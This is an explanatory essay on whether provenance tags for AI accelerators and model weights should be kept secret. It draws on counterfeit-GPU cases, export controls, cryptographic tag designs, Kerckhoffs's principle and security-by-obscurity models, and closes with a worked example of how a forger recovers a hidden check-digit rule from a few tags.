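# Should cryptographic provenance tags for AI hardware and model weights be kept secret to prevent counterfeiting?

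## What is a provenance tag, and how can it be counterfeited?

A provenance tag is any code, signature or proof attached to an object or file that indicates who made it. Medicines and banknotes have long carried such tags, and AI accelerators and files of model weights can carry them too. An AI accelerator is a chip built to train or run AI models, such as a data-centre GPU (graphics processing unit). Nvidia is the best-known maker. Model weights are the numbers that a model learned in training, and anyone who has the file and suitable hardware can run the model.

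A forger faces different problems with chips and with weights files. A chip is very hard to manufacture, but the markings on its lid are only ink or etching. A weights file is easy to copy, and each copy is bit-for-bit identical to the original. In both cases, the tag's designers must decide how much about it to publish. If they explain publicly how to tell a genuine tag from a fake, buyers can check tags themselves, but forgers can read the explanation too.

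### Who wants to know

Buyers need a way to check provenance because they cannot see what they are paying for. Many of the cases that reach the press concern consumer graphics cards, which are cheaper than data-centre chips but can be faked in the same ways. Tom's Hardware's *German scammer dupes two different buyers into spending thousands* describes two people who paid 1,800 and 2,250 euros for used RTX 5090 cards when a new one started at 4,999. Someone had removed the processor and memory from both cards. The first buyer had met the seller in person and seen an invoice, but later found that the serial number on the card differed from the one on the box. The seller had scratched the serial number off the other card. People who download model weights face the same risk and have fewer clues, because a tampered file may still run normally.

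Makers care because a counterfeit uses their name to sell. Kilcullen (2015), in *Authentication Based Solutions to Counterfeiting of Manufactured Goods*, treats counterfeiting as a kind of identity theft. His example is a drug company that follows a rival's published patent, makes a pill with the full dose of the active ingredient, and sells it in the rival's packaging. A laboratory would find nothing wrong with the pill because only the name on the box is false, so a quality test cannot replace a provenance tag. This is the normal case for model weights, because a pirated copy is as good as the original.

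Export authorities are the newest interested party. The United States has restricted sales of its most advanced AI chips to China since 2022. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) cites an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 of these chips into China in 2024 and 2025. Jacob Feldgoise, the researcher Tavenner interviews, stresses that such figures are uncertain because they combine the schemes investigators have found with a guess about the rest. He also explains that chips are easy to divert because a chip may pass from its designer through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches a user, and it can be diverted at each step.

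At the end of November 2026, Nvidia announced that non-US "neoclouds", younger cloud firms that rent out AI chips, would have to run its Fleet Intelligence software. According to IANS's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips*, the software verifies the identity and location of Nvidia products for audits by the US Commerce Department. It already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs, and Nvidia also plans physical inspections, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would go further. The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips* explains that it would require chipmakers to track the location of their advanced processors and notify the government of suspected diversion. All of these measures depend on a reliable tag, because a report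 that chip 40715 is in Singapore is worth little if another chip can send it.

### Codes that anyone can make

A serial number is a number that the maker gives to one item and to no other, such as the 40715 just mentioned. Anyone can print one. Only a person with access to the maker's records can check whether the maker ever issued it, and sellers do not always care. Levine (2020), in *The Die is Cast*, recalls how the US Government Accountability Office, the auditor of Congress, set up a fictitious company in 2011 and asked suppliers of military-grade chips for part numbers that belonged to no real component. At least 40 offers came back from vendors in China, and a handful of the vendors delivered. (A part number names a type of product and a serial number a single item, but printing either proves equally little.)

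A check digit is computed from the other digits of a number to catch copying errors. One simple rule is to add up the digits and append whatever digit brings the total to a multiple of ten. The digits of 40715 sum to 17, so the check digit is 3 and the full number is 407153. If a clerk types 407753 by mistake, the digits sum to 26 and the computer rejects the entry. Anyone who knows the rule can both make and check such numbers.

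A hash works on the same principle but on a far larger scale. A hash function condenses data of any length into a short string, which the *Digital Signature Standard (DSS)* (2023) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls a message digest. The common function SHA-256 turns a hundred-gigabyte weights file into 64 characters, and changing a single weight produces a completely different string. Anybody can compute and compare hashes, so if a developer publishes the hash of its file on its own website, a user can confirm that a download from elsewhere is the same file. But a hash alone doesn't show where a file came from, because a forger who supplies both the file and the hash can alter the file and compute a new hash to match.

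### Codes that need a key

The maker has a key, a secret number that the forger lacks. The simpler of the two main designs is the message authentication code, or MAC, a short code computed with a secret key. NIST's glossary entry *message authentication code (MAC)* describes it as a checksum that uses a symmetric key, meaning that both sides use the same one. Let *k* be the key and *m* the message, such as "Nvidia, chip 40715". The maker computes *t* = MAC(*k*, *m*) and prints *t* on the chip. To check the chip, an inspector reads *m*, computes MAC(*k*, *m*) and compares the result with the printed tag. Making a tag and checking one therefore both require the secret key, as the LibreTexts textbook chapter *Definition* points out.

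A digital signature uses two keys. The maker generates a private key, which it keeps secret, and a matching public key, which it gives to everyone. To sign a message, the maker hashes it, runs the signing algorithm on the hash and the private key, and attaches the output *s* to the message. The inspector hashes the message with the same function, then runs a verification algorithm on the hash, *s* and the public key to find out whether the signature is valid. Anyone can perform this check, but only the holder of the private key can produce a signature that passes it.

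Whether a tag uses a MAC or a signature determines who has to be trusted. Suppose a chipmaker wants two hundred customs posts and resellers to be able to check its chips. With a MAC, it must give all of them the secret key, and any of them, or anyone who steals the key from them, can then make valid tags for fake chips. With a signature, it gives them only the public key, which can't be used to forge tags. The chipmaker could instead keep the MAC key to itself and verify tags online, but then nobody could check a chip without contacting the chipmaker.

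In a dispute, a buyer can also show a court a signed statement as proof that it came from the maker, because only the maker could have signed it. NIST calls this non-repudiation. A MAC doesn't prove this, because a buyer who can check it could also have created it.

An inspector checking a signature still needs to know whose public key they are using. A certificate chain establishes this with more signatures, which link a device's public key to the maker's root key. For example, the maker uses the root key to sign a statement that a certain key belongs to the factory, and the factory uses that key to sign a statement that another key belongs to chip 40715. An inspector who trusts the root's public key can follow the chain down to the chip. Creating each link requires the private key above it, but checking the links requires only public keys. NIST describes a related practice for computers,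 in which the vendor creates a record that binds a device's attributes to its identity, and the customer compares the record with the machine that arrived.

The check now depends on the inspector having the right root. *IDevID Considerations* (2023) is an expired draft on factory-installed identities from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. It says that disclosing the list of trusted roots usually does no harm, but adding, replacing or deleting a root does. Kilcullen describes the same problem with medicines, where a counterfeiter can print the address of his own checking website on the box. He proposes a single address for the whole industry, so well known that any other address would reveal the fake.

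The last of these is attestation, a signed report in which a device states its identity and the software it runs. In *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues distinguish the attester, the device that produces the evidence, from the verifier, which evaluates it, and the relying party, which acts on the result. The process typically starts from a root of trust, the part of the chip that holds the device's identity key. In a layered design, each piece of software measures the next, usually by hashing it, before starting it, so the report covers the whole stack.

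The checker also sends a challenge, a fresh random number that the device must include in the signed report. Otherwise, anybody could record a report and replay it later. For example, a cloud customer might challenge a rented GPU and receive a signed list of its firmware. Only a holder of the device's private key can make the report. Checking it requires the maker's root public key and a list of the measurements that a healthy device should give. In one use that Birkholz and colleagues describe, a manufacturer releases its machine-learning model, or the key that decrypts it, only to a device that has passed the check.

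### Four ways to cheat

A forger can invent a tag that the maker never issued but that still passes the check. To forge a bare serial number, the forger needs only a printer. If the number includes a check digit, the forger also needs the rule for computing it. Forging a MAC or a signature requires the key or a flaw in the scheme.

A counterfeiter can also alter something genuine. In *Repair shop discovers near-perfect fake RTX 4090*, Thubron describes a graphics card whose memory chips had apparently been shaved down and laser-etched with new markings. The processor looked like one from the older RTX 3080 or 3090, but had been polished and etched as a 4090. The technician admitted that he missed it at first. Similarly, a counterfeiter can retrain a model slightly and pass on the altered weights under the original developer's name.

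A forger can copy or move a tag without understanding it. A signature covers only data, not the object that carries it, so if a forger prints one signed serial number on a thousand fake chips, all thousand pass verification. *How to Secure Supply Chains Against Counterfeit Products Using Low-Cost RFID* (Lehtonen, 2009) starts from the problem that the cheap radio tags companies attach to goods by the million can be cloned. A forger can also peel labels off real servers and stick them on dummy machines, which requires no copying. With the hollow graphics cards, the casing was kept and the chip was removed.

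Finally, the forger can steal the maker's signing key. Tags he signs with it are mathematically valid, so checking the signature alone can't distinguish them from the maker's own. The maker's only remedy is to discover the theft and tell everyone to stop accepting that key.

### Four things to hide

People who argue about whether tags should be "secret" often mean different things. The secret could be the method for checking whether a tag is accepted, the key that makes the tags, the list of tags the maker has issued, or the existence of a tag. For example, a developer might never announce that a model has a watermark (a mark deliberately put into its weights or behaviour to show where it came from).

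A provenance scheme can keep one part secret and make the rest public. In the scheme that Kilcullen proposes for medicines, the maker seals a one-off code inside each package and stores a copy in its database. The buyer opens the package and enters the code and the product's identifiers on a website. On the first check, the maker confirms that the product is genuine. On later checks, it replies with the date and time of the first, which soon exposes a code that a counterfeiter has copied onto many packages. The method is public and everybody knows that the code exists. Only the list of codes is secret, and the scheme uses no signing key. It is a design on paper and has had no field trial.

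Nobody proposes to publish signing keys, since NIST makes the security of a signature system depend on keeping them secret. The dispute is over the other three. Cryptographers mostly follow Kerckhoffs's principle, which says a system must stay secure even when the opponent knows everything about it except the key, and so would publish the method. Those who favour hiding more reply that a forger has to spend time and money on each thing he must find out. But hiding more can also reduce the number of people able to check. Lehtonen concludes from his models of counterfeiters' business that checking more products is the best way to improve existing technical countermeasures. He modelled branded goods in supply chains, though, and a data-centre chip worth thousands of dollars may justify a slower and more expensive check.

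For each attack, someone who favours secrecy can hope to put a different obstacle in the forger's way:

| Attack | Hide the checking method | Hide the key | Hide the list of issued tags | Hide the tag's existence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invent a new tag | He must work out the rule from samples | He cannot compute a valid code | He must guess a number on the list | He leaves the hidden tag out |
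| Alter a genuine item | He does not know which details count | He cannot compute a code for the altered version | His altered number may not be listed | He may destroy the mark unawares, or leave it in as evidence |
| Copy or move a genuine tag | None if the copy is exact | None for a printed code; a key inside a chip must first be extracted | He must get hold of a real item first | He may copy the visible tag and miss the hidden one |
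| Steal the key | He has the key but may not know how to use it | None: this secret is already lost | His new tags are missing from the list | His tags lack a second mark that he has never heard of |

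## Why do cryptographers assume that the forger knows the design?

The assumption comes from military signalling. In January 1883, when armies were learning to send secret orders by telegraph, a French military journal printed the first half of *La cryptographie militaire*, a survey of ciphers by the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs. The survey distinguishes between two situations. A few people who want to exchange letters for a while can use almost any ingenious trick. The commanders of an army need a system that will serve them indefinitely. They can't change it whenever they like, and many of them will carry it to places where the enemy may capture it.

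Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a military cipher. The second, which now carries his name, calls for a system that works without secrecy and that the enemy can steal "without causing trouble", as Petitcolas (2023) translates it in *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. The others are that the cipher should be unbreakable in practice, that its users can remember the key without notes and change it at will, that it suits the telegraph, that one person can carry and operate it, and that it is easy to use.

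Kerckhoffs was referring to the secrecy of the system's physical parts, such as tables, codebooks and machines, rather than of the key. The French army used a codebook, a dictionary that replaced words and syllables with numbers. Everyone who wrote or read messages needed a copy, so the army might lose its cipher in any skirmish, and in practice only commanders-in-chief could have one. He added that even without suspecting junior staff of taking bribes, one could see that too many people had the book. He rejected an Austrian officer's improved grille (a plate with cut-out windows for writing a message's letters in scrambled order) for the same reason, although he thought it might be unbreakable.

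Kerckhoffs disagreed with experts of his day who said that a wartime order only has to stay secret for three or four hours, and that the army could always change the key. A message from a besieged town matters for longer than that, an enemy who has worked out one message can read every other message in the same key, and armies on a long campaign don't change keys as often as they plan to. Provenance tags have to resist forgery for even longer, since a data-centre chip may stay in use for years with its original tag.

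The American mathematician Claude Shannon later shortened the requirement to "the enemy knows the system", which cryptographers call Shannon's maxim. Petitcolas draws a broader rule from Kerckhoffs's list, that a designer should have few secrets and make them easy to replace, because each one is a place where the system can break. Gantmann and Akhawe point out in *(Re)-introducing La Cryptographie Militaire*, their preface to an English edition, that people tend to forget about replacement.

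None of this obliges a designer to publish anything. An unsigned encyclopedia article, also called *Kerckhoffs' Principle*, quotes a 2009 comment by the security researcher Steven Bellovin. He reads Kerckhoffs as saying only that the system must remain secure when the enemy has a copy, not "publish everything" or "keep everything secret". A former NSA official had told him that designers at the US signals intelligence agency assumed that serial number 1 of any new device went to the Kremlin. Once a design meets that standard, Bellovin sees nothing wrong with hiding it as well. The British codebreakers who attacked the German Enigma machine were hindered partly because they didn't know how its keyboard connected to its rotors, a detail that wasn't part of the key.

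Bellovin is right about the requirement, but Kerckhoffs went further. Two pages after his list of requirements, he told the war ministry to give up secret methods and accept only a system that military schools could teach openly and neighbouring countries could copy. He argued that officers who had never learned to break ciphers would keep making the blunders that give away keys.

### The forger's game

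A cipher has to keep the enemy from reading, while a tag has to keep him from writing. To carry Kerckhoffs's principle over to tags, cryptographers imagine a game between a forger and a referee:

1. The referee draws a key at random. He gives the forger a complete description of how to make and check tags, and in a signature scheme the public key too.
2. The forger names any item he likes, such as "Nvidia, chip 40715", and the referee gives him the genuine tag for it. The forger can do this many times and can study each tag before he names the next item.
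3. The forger hands in one item and one tag. He wins if the checking method accepts the tag and he never asked for that item in step 2.

These terms favor the forger. A real counterfeiter can buy genuine chips and read their tags, but he usually can't tell the maker what to sign. The forger also wins the game if he produces a valid tag for a nonsensical serial number, which would be useless to a real counterfeiter. Designers accept these terms because they can't predict which tags a forger will obtain or which forgeries will be worth money. A scheme that is secure in this game is called existentially unforgeable under chosen-message attack, and it is also secure against a forger with fewer advantages.

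The forger's winning probability is his chance of success averaged over the keys the referee might have drawn and his own random choices. If the tag is a check digit, the forger always wins because he knows the rule from step 1. If it is a six-digit code that depends on a good secret key, a blind guess wins one time in a million.

The security level also takes into account how much computation an attack needs. If an attack takes *T* steps and wins with probability *p*, the forger needs about *T*/*p* steps for each success. A scheme has *n*-bit security if every known attack needs at least 2ⁿ steps per success. Designers today commonly aim for 128 bits. A computer performing a trillion steps per second would take about ten billion billion years to complete 2¹²⁸ steps.

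The game covers only new tags made without the key, so a scheme can pass this test and still be vulnerable to a forger who copies a genuine tag or steals the key.

### A hidden method is a poor key

Anything a forger needs but doesn't know works as a key. A chipmaker that hides its checking method therefore has two keys, and the hidden method is a much worse key than the original one.

A proper key is a random number, with every value equally likely. An engineer designing a checking method instead combines familiar parts, such as an arrangement of the fields, a standard function and a few constants. Suppose that a forger's own engineers could list a million plausible designs. Hiding the choice among them adds at most 20 bits of security, because 2²⁰ is just over a million. The maker could get the same 20 bits by making the real key 20 binary digits longer, with almost no extra effort. The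 maker also can't know whether the true number of plausible designs is a million or a thousand. If the method contains long random constants, it is hard to guess, but those constants are then a key, and the maker should guard them as one.

Every device that checks tags must also contain the method. According to the article that quotes Bellovin, a determined opponent buys or steals such a device and copies its memory, runs its software in a debugger, or takes the chip apart under a microscope. A scanner that checks digital signatures normally holds nothing worth stealing, but it does if the method is kept secret.

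Pavlovic (2011), in *Gaming security by obscurity*, asks why a program should be harder to hide than a key when a computer stores both as strings of bits. He answers that encrypted data only have to stay unreadable until someone with the key decrypts them, whereas a hidden program has to run while it stays unreadable. Theorists have proved that this is impossible for some programs, because any version that does the same job reveals the original code. Pavlovic thinks reverse engineering works well enough on other programs that nobody should count on its being hard.

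A tag's design is harder to keep secret than its signing key because more people have to know it. A maker can generate the key inside a sealed hardware module and never show it to an employee. But engineers can't build a scanner without understanding what it checks, and the scanner's manufacturer and repair contractors learn a good deal about the method too. Kerckhoffs's codebook was hard to keep secret for the same reason.

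A leaked method is also slow to replace. A new key takes a second to generate, although distributing it can take much longer. A new method takes months to design and test, and the maker must then install it in every scanner. The maker must also decide what to do about chips it has already sold, whose tags use the old method, because forgers will keep making such tags if scanners still accept them.

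### What a sealed checker gives away

Even if nobody ever opens a scanner or bribes an engineer, a forger who can use the scanner can experiment with it. Suppose it examines the markings on a chip's lid and shows a green or red light. The forger makes an exact copy of a genuine lid, which the scanner accepts, and then twelve more copies, each with one detail changed, such as the typeface or the depth of the etching. If the scanner judges each detail separately, he can learn from twelve scans which of these details he must copy accurately and which he can neglect, without knowing how the scanner works.

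The forger can attack short codes by brute force. If a scanner checks ten guesses a second, he can try every six-digit code in about 28 hours. For this reason, stricter versions of the forger's game for MACs also let him submit guesses and find out which ones pass. In a signature scheme, he has the public key and can check guesses himself. Guessing hardly helps him against a sound scheme. With a good 128-bit MAC, a billion guesses give him about three chances in 10³⁰ of success.

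A maker that checks tags online can slow a forger down by limiting the number of tries and logging every query. But a patient forger can also test his work by shipping a few fakes and seeing which come back.

### Does openness help the forger as much as the defender?

The argument so far shows that a hidden method is weak protection on its own, but not that hiding it does any harm. Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, gave the best-known argument that secrecy might make no difference either way. *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, his 2002 paper, applies a statistical model of software testing to security flaws. Testers find common bugs quickly and rare ones slowly. After a long period of testing and repair, the chance that the next test exposes a failure is roughly *K*/*t*, where *t* is the time already spent on testing and *K* reflects how good the code was at the start.

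Hiding the design makes every bug λ times harder to find, for outside testers as well as attackers. The attacker works λ times more slowly, as people who favour secrecy expect, but the testers also leave more bugs behind, and the two effects cancel. With *K* = 1, 10,000 hours of testing and λ = 5, an attacker on the open system finds a flaw about once in 10,000 hours. In the closed system, the testers' 10,000 hours are equivalent to only 2,000, so somebody with full access would find a flaw about every 2,000 hours. The attacker lacks that access and works at a fifth of the speed, so he also needs about 10,000 hours.

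The cancellation fails if the defenders can see the design and the attackers can't. The attacker's success rate then falls to *K*/(λ*t*), so secrecy helps the defenders. Anderson replies that a commercial product may have a few dozen testers inside the company and tens of thousands outside, so the outsiders soon do nearly all the testing.

Many readers took the result to mean that open systems are no better than closed ones. Anderson corrected them in a later chapter, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*. The theorem holds only when there are many independent bugs, which people find at random and fix immediately. He wanted it to direct attention to the cases where these conditions fail, which are common. According to a study he cites, IBM fixed bugs in its mainframe software the eighth time somebody reported them. Anderson's own team once gave a vendor nine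 months' notice before publishing a flaw, and the vendor spent that time arguing about which department was to blame.

Provenance tags fit the conditions badly. The software around a tag, such as the program that reads a certificate, is ordinary code with ordinary bugs, and Anderson's model may suit it well enough. But the rule that decides which tags are valid is short, and a single flaw in it can let a forger make as many tags as he likes. The maker can't always repair the flaw, because the chips are already in customers' racks. This seems to me a reason to publish the rule before the first chip ships, when a reviewer's discovery can still change the design. Bellovin and Bush (2002), in *Security Through Obscurity Dangerous*, say that open analysis of ciphers has repeatedly found weaknesses that the designers missed. Someone could instead argue for hiding the rule, since a public report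 of an unfixable flaw mainly helps forgers, but that argument seems weaker to me.

But publishing a design doesn't guarantee that anyone will examine it. Anderson notes that assurance depends on the scrutiny a component actually gets, not the scrutiny it could get. He doubts that volunteers will study dull components such as smartcard drivers as closely as a hostile government might. A maker who publishes a tag scheme may therefore have to pay people to attack it.

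### Who bothers to open a closed system

Anderson treats the search for bugs as random. *The False Allure of "Security by Obscurity"* (Park and Park, 2026) instead models hackers who choose which system to examine. The hackers are either good, and report the flaws they find, or bad, and exploit them. Examining a closed system takes resources, while examining an open one takes none. The bad hackers generally gain more from a discovery.

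A simplified example with invented numbers shows the mechanism. A good hacker and a bad hacker each choose to examine either an open system or a closed one. Finding the flaw in either system is worth 2 to the good hacker and 10 to the bad one, but examining the closed system reduces either hacker's payoff by 3. If both choose the same system, each has an even chance of finding the flaw first. The good hacker won't examine the closed system, because he would lose 3 to gain at most 2. The bad hacker chooses the closed system because he nets 7 by examining it alone, compared with an expected 5 from competing for the open one. The good hacker therefore finds the flaw in the open system, and the bad hacker finds the flaw in the closed system. This is an equilibrium because neither can do better by switching systems alone.

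Park and Park prove that the same ordering holds with many hackers and many systems, provided enough hackers take part. The proof also requires that some good hackers can examine an open system at no cost. If everyone bears even a small cost, the result is no longer guaranteed, though they give reasons to expect it in practice. They call this the first rigorous model of the question but don't cite Anderson's theorem or Pavlovic's games. The model covers bug-hunting in systems that somebody can repair, so it applies only partly to tags. A good hacker who finds a flaw in a chip's tag can't fix the chips already sold, but he can warn buyers and get the next generation changed.

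The selection effect probably holds for tags. A university group has little reason to spend months taking apart an undocumented scanner, but a gang selling fake data-centre chips has a strong one. Legal threats would add to the difference. Anderson describes some early provenance checks, in which a phone refused to charge a cloned battery, and Sony's PlayStation 2 ran a similar check on memory cartridges. Sony's authentication chips also contained the encryption algorithm for DVDs, so anyone who reverse-engineered them risked prosecution under US copyright law. That risk would worry a researcher or a rival company more than a counterfeiter, who is already breaking the law.

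### One attack or many

Military people have never been persuaded that secrecy is useless. Wikipedia's *Security through obscurity* says the law professor Peter Swire wrote about the trade-off between the view that security through obscurity is an illusion and the wartime slogan "loose lips sink ships". His 2004 model, which was meant to reconcile the two views, compares how much a disclosure helps attackers with how much it helps defenders. Disclosing a ship's sailing date helps the enemy a great deal and the crew not at all. If a software company publishes its code, attackers may learn little that they couldn't have found out anyway, while users and outside experts can repair it.

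In Swire's model, hiding a defence works best when attacks are few, when attackers learn little from each attempt or can't tell one another what they learned, and when defenders can change the defence between attacks. A covered pit, for example, catches the first intruder and perhaps the second, but if earlier intruders escape and tell others, it won't catch the hundredth unless the defender keeps digging new pits.

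Swire's reasoning weighs strongly against relying on a secret checking method in a widely sold scanner. The forger can try thousands of tags in private and lose nothing when one fails. He can sell what he learns, and the maker can't easily change the method. The reasoning gives more support to a hidden detail that a few inspectors check occasionally, as central banks do with some features of banknotes.

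### Obscurity as the difficulty of finding an attack

Pavlovic goes further than Swire and challenges Kerckhoffs's principle itself. In game theory, a player has imperfect information if he knows what kind of opponent he faces but not the opponent's hidden cards, and incomplete information if he doesn't know even the kind of opponent. Pavlovic compares the key to the cards and the design to the kind of opponent. The principle then amounts to a decision to treat cryptography as a game of imperfect information, and Pavlovic sees no reason to treat all of security that way. A childproof lock, for instance, has no key and works only because toddlers don't understand the mechanism.

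Pavlovic also objects that cryptographers assume too much about attackers. They accept that an attacker has limited computing power, but they take for granted that he will find any efficient attack that exists. Finding one also takes work, which Pavlovic proposes to measure by the number of steps needed to derive the attack from a description of the system. He calls this the attack's logical complexity. He imagines a system that anyone could break quickly, but only with a method that would also yield a proof that P ≠ NP, a major open problem in mathematics. Most computer scientists believe that P ≠ NP, so a proof, and with it an attack, may well exist, but nobody has found one. Pavlovic remarks that the system could safely guard a million dollars, because there is a million-dollar prize for the proof.

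This is a serious argument, but it doesn't support hiding the checking method. Pavlovic assumes throughout that the attacker has the system's code, because reverse engineering is easy, and that the attack itself stays obscure. He also doesn't show how to build a practical system with high logical complexity, and leaves much of the theory to future work. Attacks may also be getting easier to find. Park and Park observe that AI tools now find software flaws with unprecedented efficiency and have put the search within reach of many more people. If so, a maker has less reason to hope that a hard-to-spot weakness in its tags will go unnoticed.

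Another of Pavlovic's ideas is more useful to a maker. He points out that attackers can query a system as often as they like, while the system usually learns nothing about them. In a toy game where two players push at each other's borders, a defender who only fortifies his territory is at a disadvantage, but one who lets the attacker in and studies him can win in the long run. A chipmaker could do something similar by recording who checks which serial numbers and from where. It could make the checking method public and keep secret what it learns about the forger.

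### Secret algorithms that governments trust

Governments use classified algorithms even though their cryptographers know Kerckhoffs's principle. The article that quotes Bellovin advises readers to dismiss security claims about secret designs but makes an exception for the major intelligence agencies, because they employ their own codebreakers. Wikipedia adds that obscurity was more widely accepted when nearly all well-informed cryptographers worked for such agencies. Anderson's model explains why this could be reasonable. If insiders who can see the whole design do almost all of the testing, the two effects no longer cancel and secrecy slows only the attacker.

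The NSA's Skipjack cipher is a good example of this practice. The agency kept the design classified until 1998. Soon after it was published, outside cryptographers found an attack on a version with 31 of the cipher's 32 rounds, but not on the full cipher. Skipjack's security had not depended on keeping the design secret, as one would expect from an agency that assumed the Kremlin had the first unit.

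A chipmaker can't easily copy this arrangement. An intelligence agency issues its equipment to vetted people, tracks each device and can recall them all, but a chipmaker sells to strangers and wants customs officers and resellers in many countries to check its products. It is also unlikely to employ enough codebreakers to replace outside review, and even if it did, buyers would have to trust the company's own report of what they found.

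### Secrecy as an extra layer

In CERIAS's *Security Through Obscurity*, Eugene Spafford takes some of the blame for spreading the slogan "no security through obscurity" in the early 1990s. He traces it to Kerckhoffs's point that a mechanism is weak if its strength depends on a secret algorithm. The slogan is broader because it also rules out leaving a sound method unpublished.

The forger's game can distinguish a maker that hides its design as an extra precaution from one that has no other protection. The test compares the forger's probability of winning without the design to his probability with it. The probability is negligible in both cases for a good signature scheme, but for a secret rule with no key it rises to 1 once he has the design. To run this test honestly, a maker has to give the full description and enough time to someone who wants to break the scheme, rather than ask its own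 engineers whether they feel safe.

Extra secrecy still has drawbacks, because fewer outsiders examine the design and a company that believes its method is hidden may put off repairing it. The maker can avoid most of these problems by publishing the method that everyone relies on and hiding something else. For example, it could publish the signature scheme and the checking software, and tell only its own investigators about a few small irregularities in the etching on the lid. If a forger discovers the irregularities, the investigators lose a clue, but every buyer can still check the signature.

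## Can a secret check-digit rule stop a forger?

Check digits show clearly what hiding a method can achieve, because they have no key and the method is all the maker can hide. In January 1954, Hans Peter Luhn of IBM applied for a patent on a hand-held, stylus-operated device that calculated check digits. In *Computer for verifying numbers*, Luhn (1960) had in mind firms that order, make, ship and bill many parts by number, and whose staff sometimes swap two digits when copying a number.

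According to *Secure Data Transmission* (Kirtland, 2016), 79.1% of copying errors change a single digit and 10.2% swap two neighbouring digits. Adding up the digits catches any error in one digit but misses all swaps, since 407153 and 470153 have the same total.

### The Luhn rule and other weighted sums

Luhn's rule doubles every second digit, so that what a digit contributes depends on its place. If doubling gives a two-digit result, the clerk adds those two digits together, so 7 becomes 14 and then 5. Luhn's own example is the part number 4872148:

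| Digit | 4 | 8 | 7 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubled? | yes | no | yes | no | yes | no | yes |
| Counts as | 8 | 8 | 5 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 7 |

The bottom row adds up to 36, so the check digit is 4, which brings the total to 40, and the full number is 48721484. If a clerk swaps the 8 and the 7 and types 47821484, the total is 41 and the computer rejects it. The University of New Brunswick's *Secrets of the LUHN-10 Algorithm* shows that the rule catches every single wrong digit and 88 of the 90 possible swaps of unequal neighbours. It misses only 09 typed as 90 and the reverse, because a doubled 9 becomes 18, whose digits add up to 9 again.

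Many other rules are plain weighted sums. The maker multiplies the digits d₁ to dₙ, including the check digit, by fixed weights w₁ to wₙ, and chooses the check digit so that the total is divisible by some number *M*:

w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ ≡ 0 (mod *M*)

The notation means that the two sides leave the same remainder when divided by *M*. If a clerk writes *b* instead of *a* in position *i*, the total changes by wᵢ(*b* − *a*). When *M* is 10 or more, the check always catches this error if wᵢ and *M* have no common factor. Swapping neighbouring digits *a* and *b* changes the total by (wᵢ₊₁ − wᵢ)(*a* − *b*), so the check catches every swap if the difference between the two weights has no common factor with *M*.

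With *M* = 10, no choice of weights meets both conditions. The weights must be odd to catch every wrong digit, but the difference between two odd numbers is even, so some swaps go undetected. American product barcodes alternate the weights 3 and 1, and miss a swap of neighbouring digits that differ by 5, such as 16 for 61. Older ten-digit ISBNs avoid this by using *M* = 11, which is prime, but sometimes need a check value of 10, which publishers print as X. Verhoeff's scheme of 1969 and Damm's of 2004 combine the digits through a table instead of adding them, and catch all single-digit errors and neighbour swaps with one ordinary check digit.

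### A valid number every time

Better error detection doesn't hinder a forger. If he knows Luhn's rule and wants to number a fake part 5000001, he calculates that the digits add up to 3 under the rule, appends a 7, and has a valid number. He can do the same for every fake. Kirtland cites German banknotes, whose serial numbers ended in a Verhoeff-type check digit. The digit helped banks notice misread numbers, but any forger who looked up the rule could number his notes correctly.

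The University of New Brunswick points out that card companies can all use the same published check-digit rule because none of them uses it for authentication. Websites use the rule to reject mistyped card numbers before checking with the card's issuer whether the account exists.

Suppose instead that a chipmaker invents its own rule and tells nobody. A forger who makes up complete numbers, including the check digit, still gets one in ten right by luck, so about 1,000 of 10,000 fake chips would carry valid numbers. If he can use a scanner, he needs at most ten tries to find the right check digit for any number. Adding more check digits makes guessing harder, but the forger has a better method.

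### Four tags give away the rule

Take a maker that numbers its chips with four digits and prints a check value after a hyphen. The check value is the remainder of w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + w₃d₃ + w₄d₄ after division by 11, and the secret weights are 3, 7, 2 and 5. The forger buys four genuine chips, marked 2310-7, 2311-1, 2320-9 and 2410-3. Each of the last three differs from 2310 in one digit, by one, so the change in the check value is the weight of that digit:

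| Tags compared | Digit that rises by 1 | Change in the check value (mod 11) | Weight found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2310-7 and 2311-1 | fourth | 1 − 7 = −6 ≡ 5 | w₄ = 5 |
| 2310-7 and 2320-9 | third | 9 − 7 = 2 | w₃ = 2 |
| 2310-7 and 2410-3 | second | 3 − 7 = −4 ≡ 7 | w₂ = 7 |

The forger gets the remaining weight, w₁, from 2310-7. The known weights contribute 3 × 7 + 1 × 2 = 23, so 2w₁ + 23 must leave remainder 7 when divided by 11. Then 2w₁ ≡ 7 − 23 = −16 ≡ 6 (mod 11), so w₁ = 3. He can now create a valid number for a chip the maker never made. For 9876, the sum is 27 + 56 + 14 + 30 = 127, which leaves remainder 6, so he prints 9876-6 and every scanner accepts it.

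Chips from one delivery often have neighbouring numbers, but any four tags will do if they give the forger four independent equations for the four unknown weights. He could also have a computer try all 11⁴ = 14,641 sets of weights. With twenty digits there would be about 7 × 10²⁰ sets, too many to search, but he could still solve for the weights using twenty suitable tags.

### If the forger guesses the wrong kind of rule

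The calculation assumes that the forger has guessed that the rule is a weighted sum modulo 11. He can test this guess without a scanner by working out the weights from four tags and checking them against others. A wrong formula matches each additional tag about one time in eleven, so the chance that it matches six is less than one in a million. If 11 fails, he can test 7, 10, 13 and 97 in the same way until one fits.

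Making the rule slightly more complicated doesn't delay the forger much. If the maker adds a secret constant to every sum, the constant cancels in the subtractions and the forger still gets three of the weights. He can't yet separate w₁ from the constant, but he knows their combined contribution when the first digit is 2, so he can forge any number that starts with 2. A fifth tag with a different first digit gives him both values. If the maker instead replaces each digit using a secret table, with a different table for each position, there are forty entries to find. The forger can choose three of them freely, because adding an amount to every entry in one table and subtracting it from every entry in another leaves the tags unchanged. So he needs 37 well-chosen tags, compared with four for the plain weighted sum.

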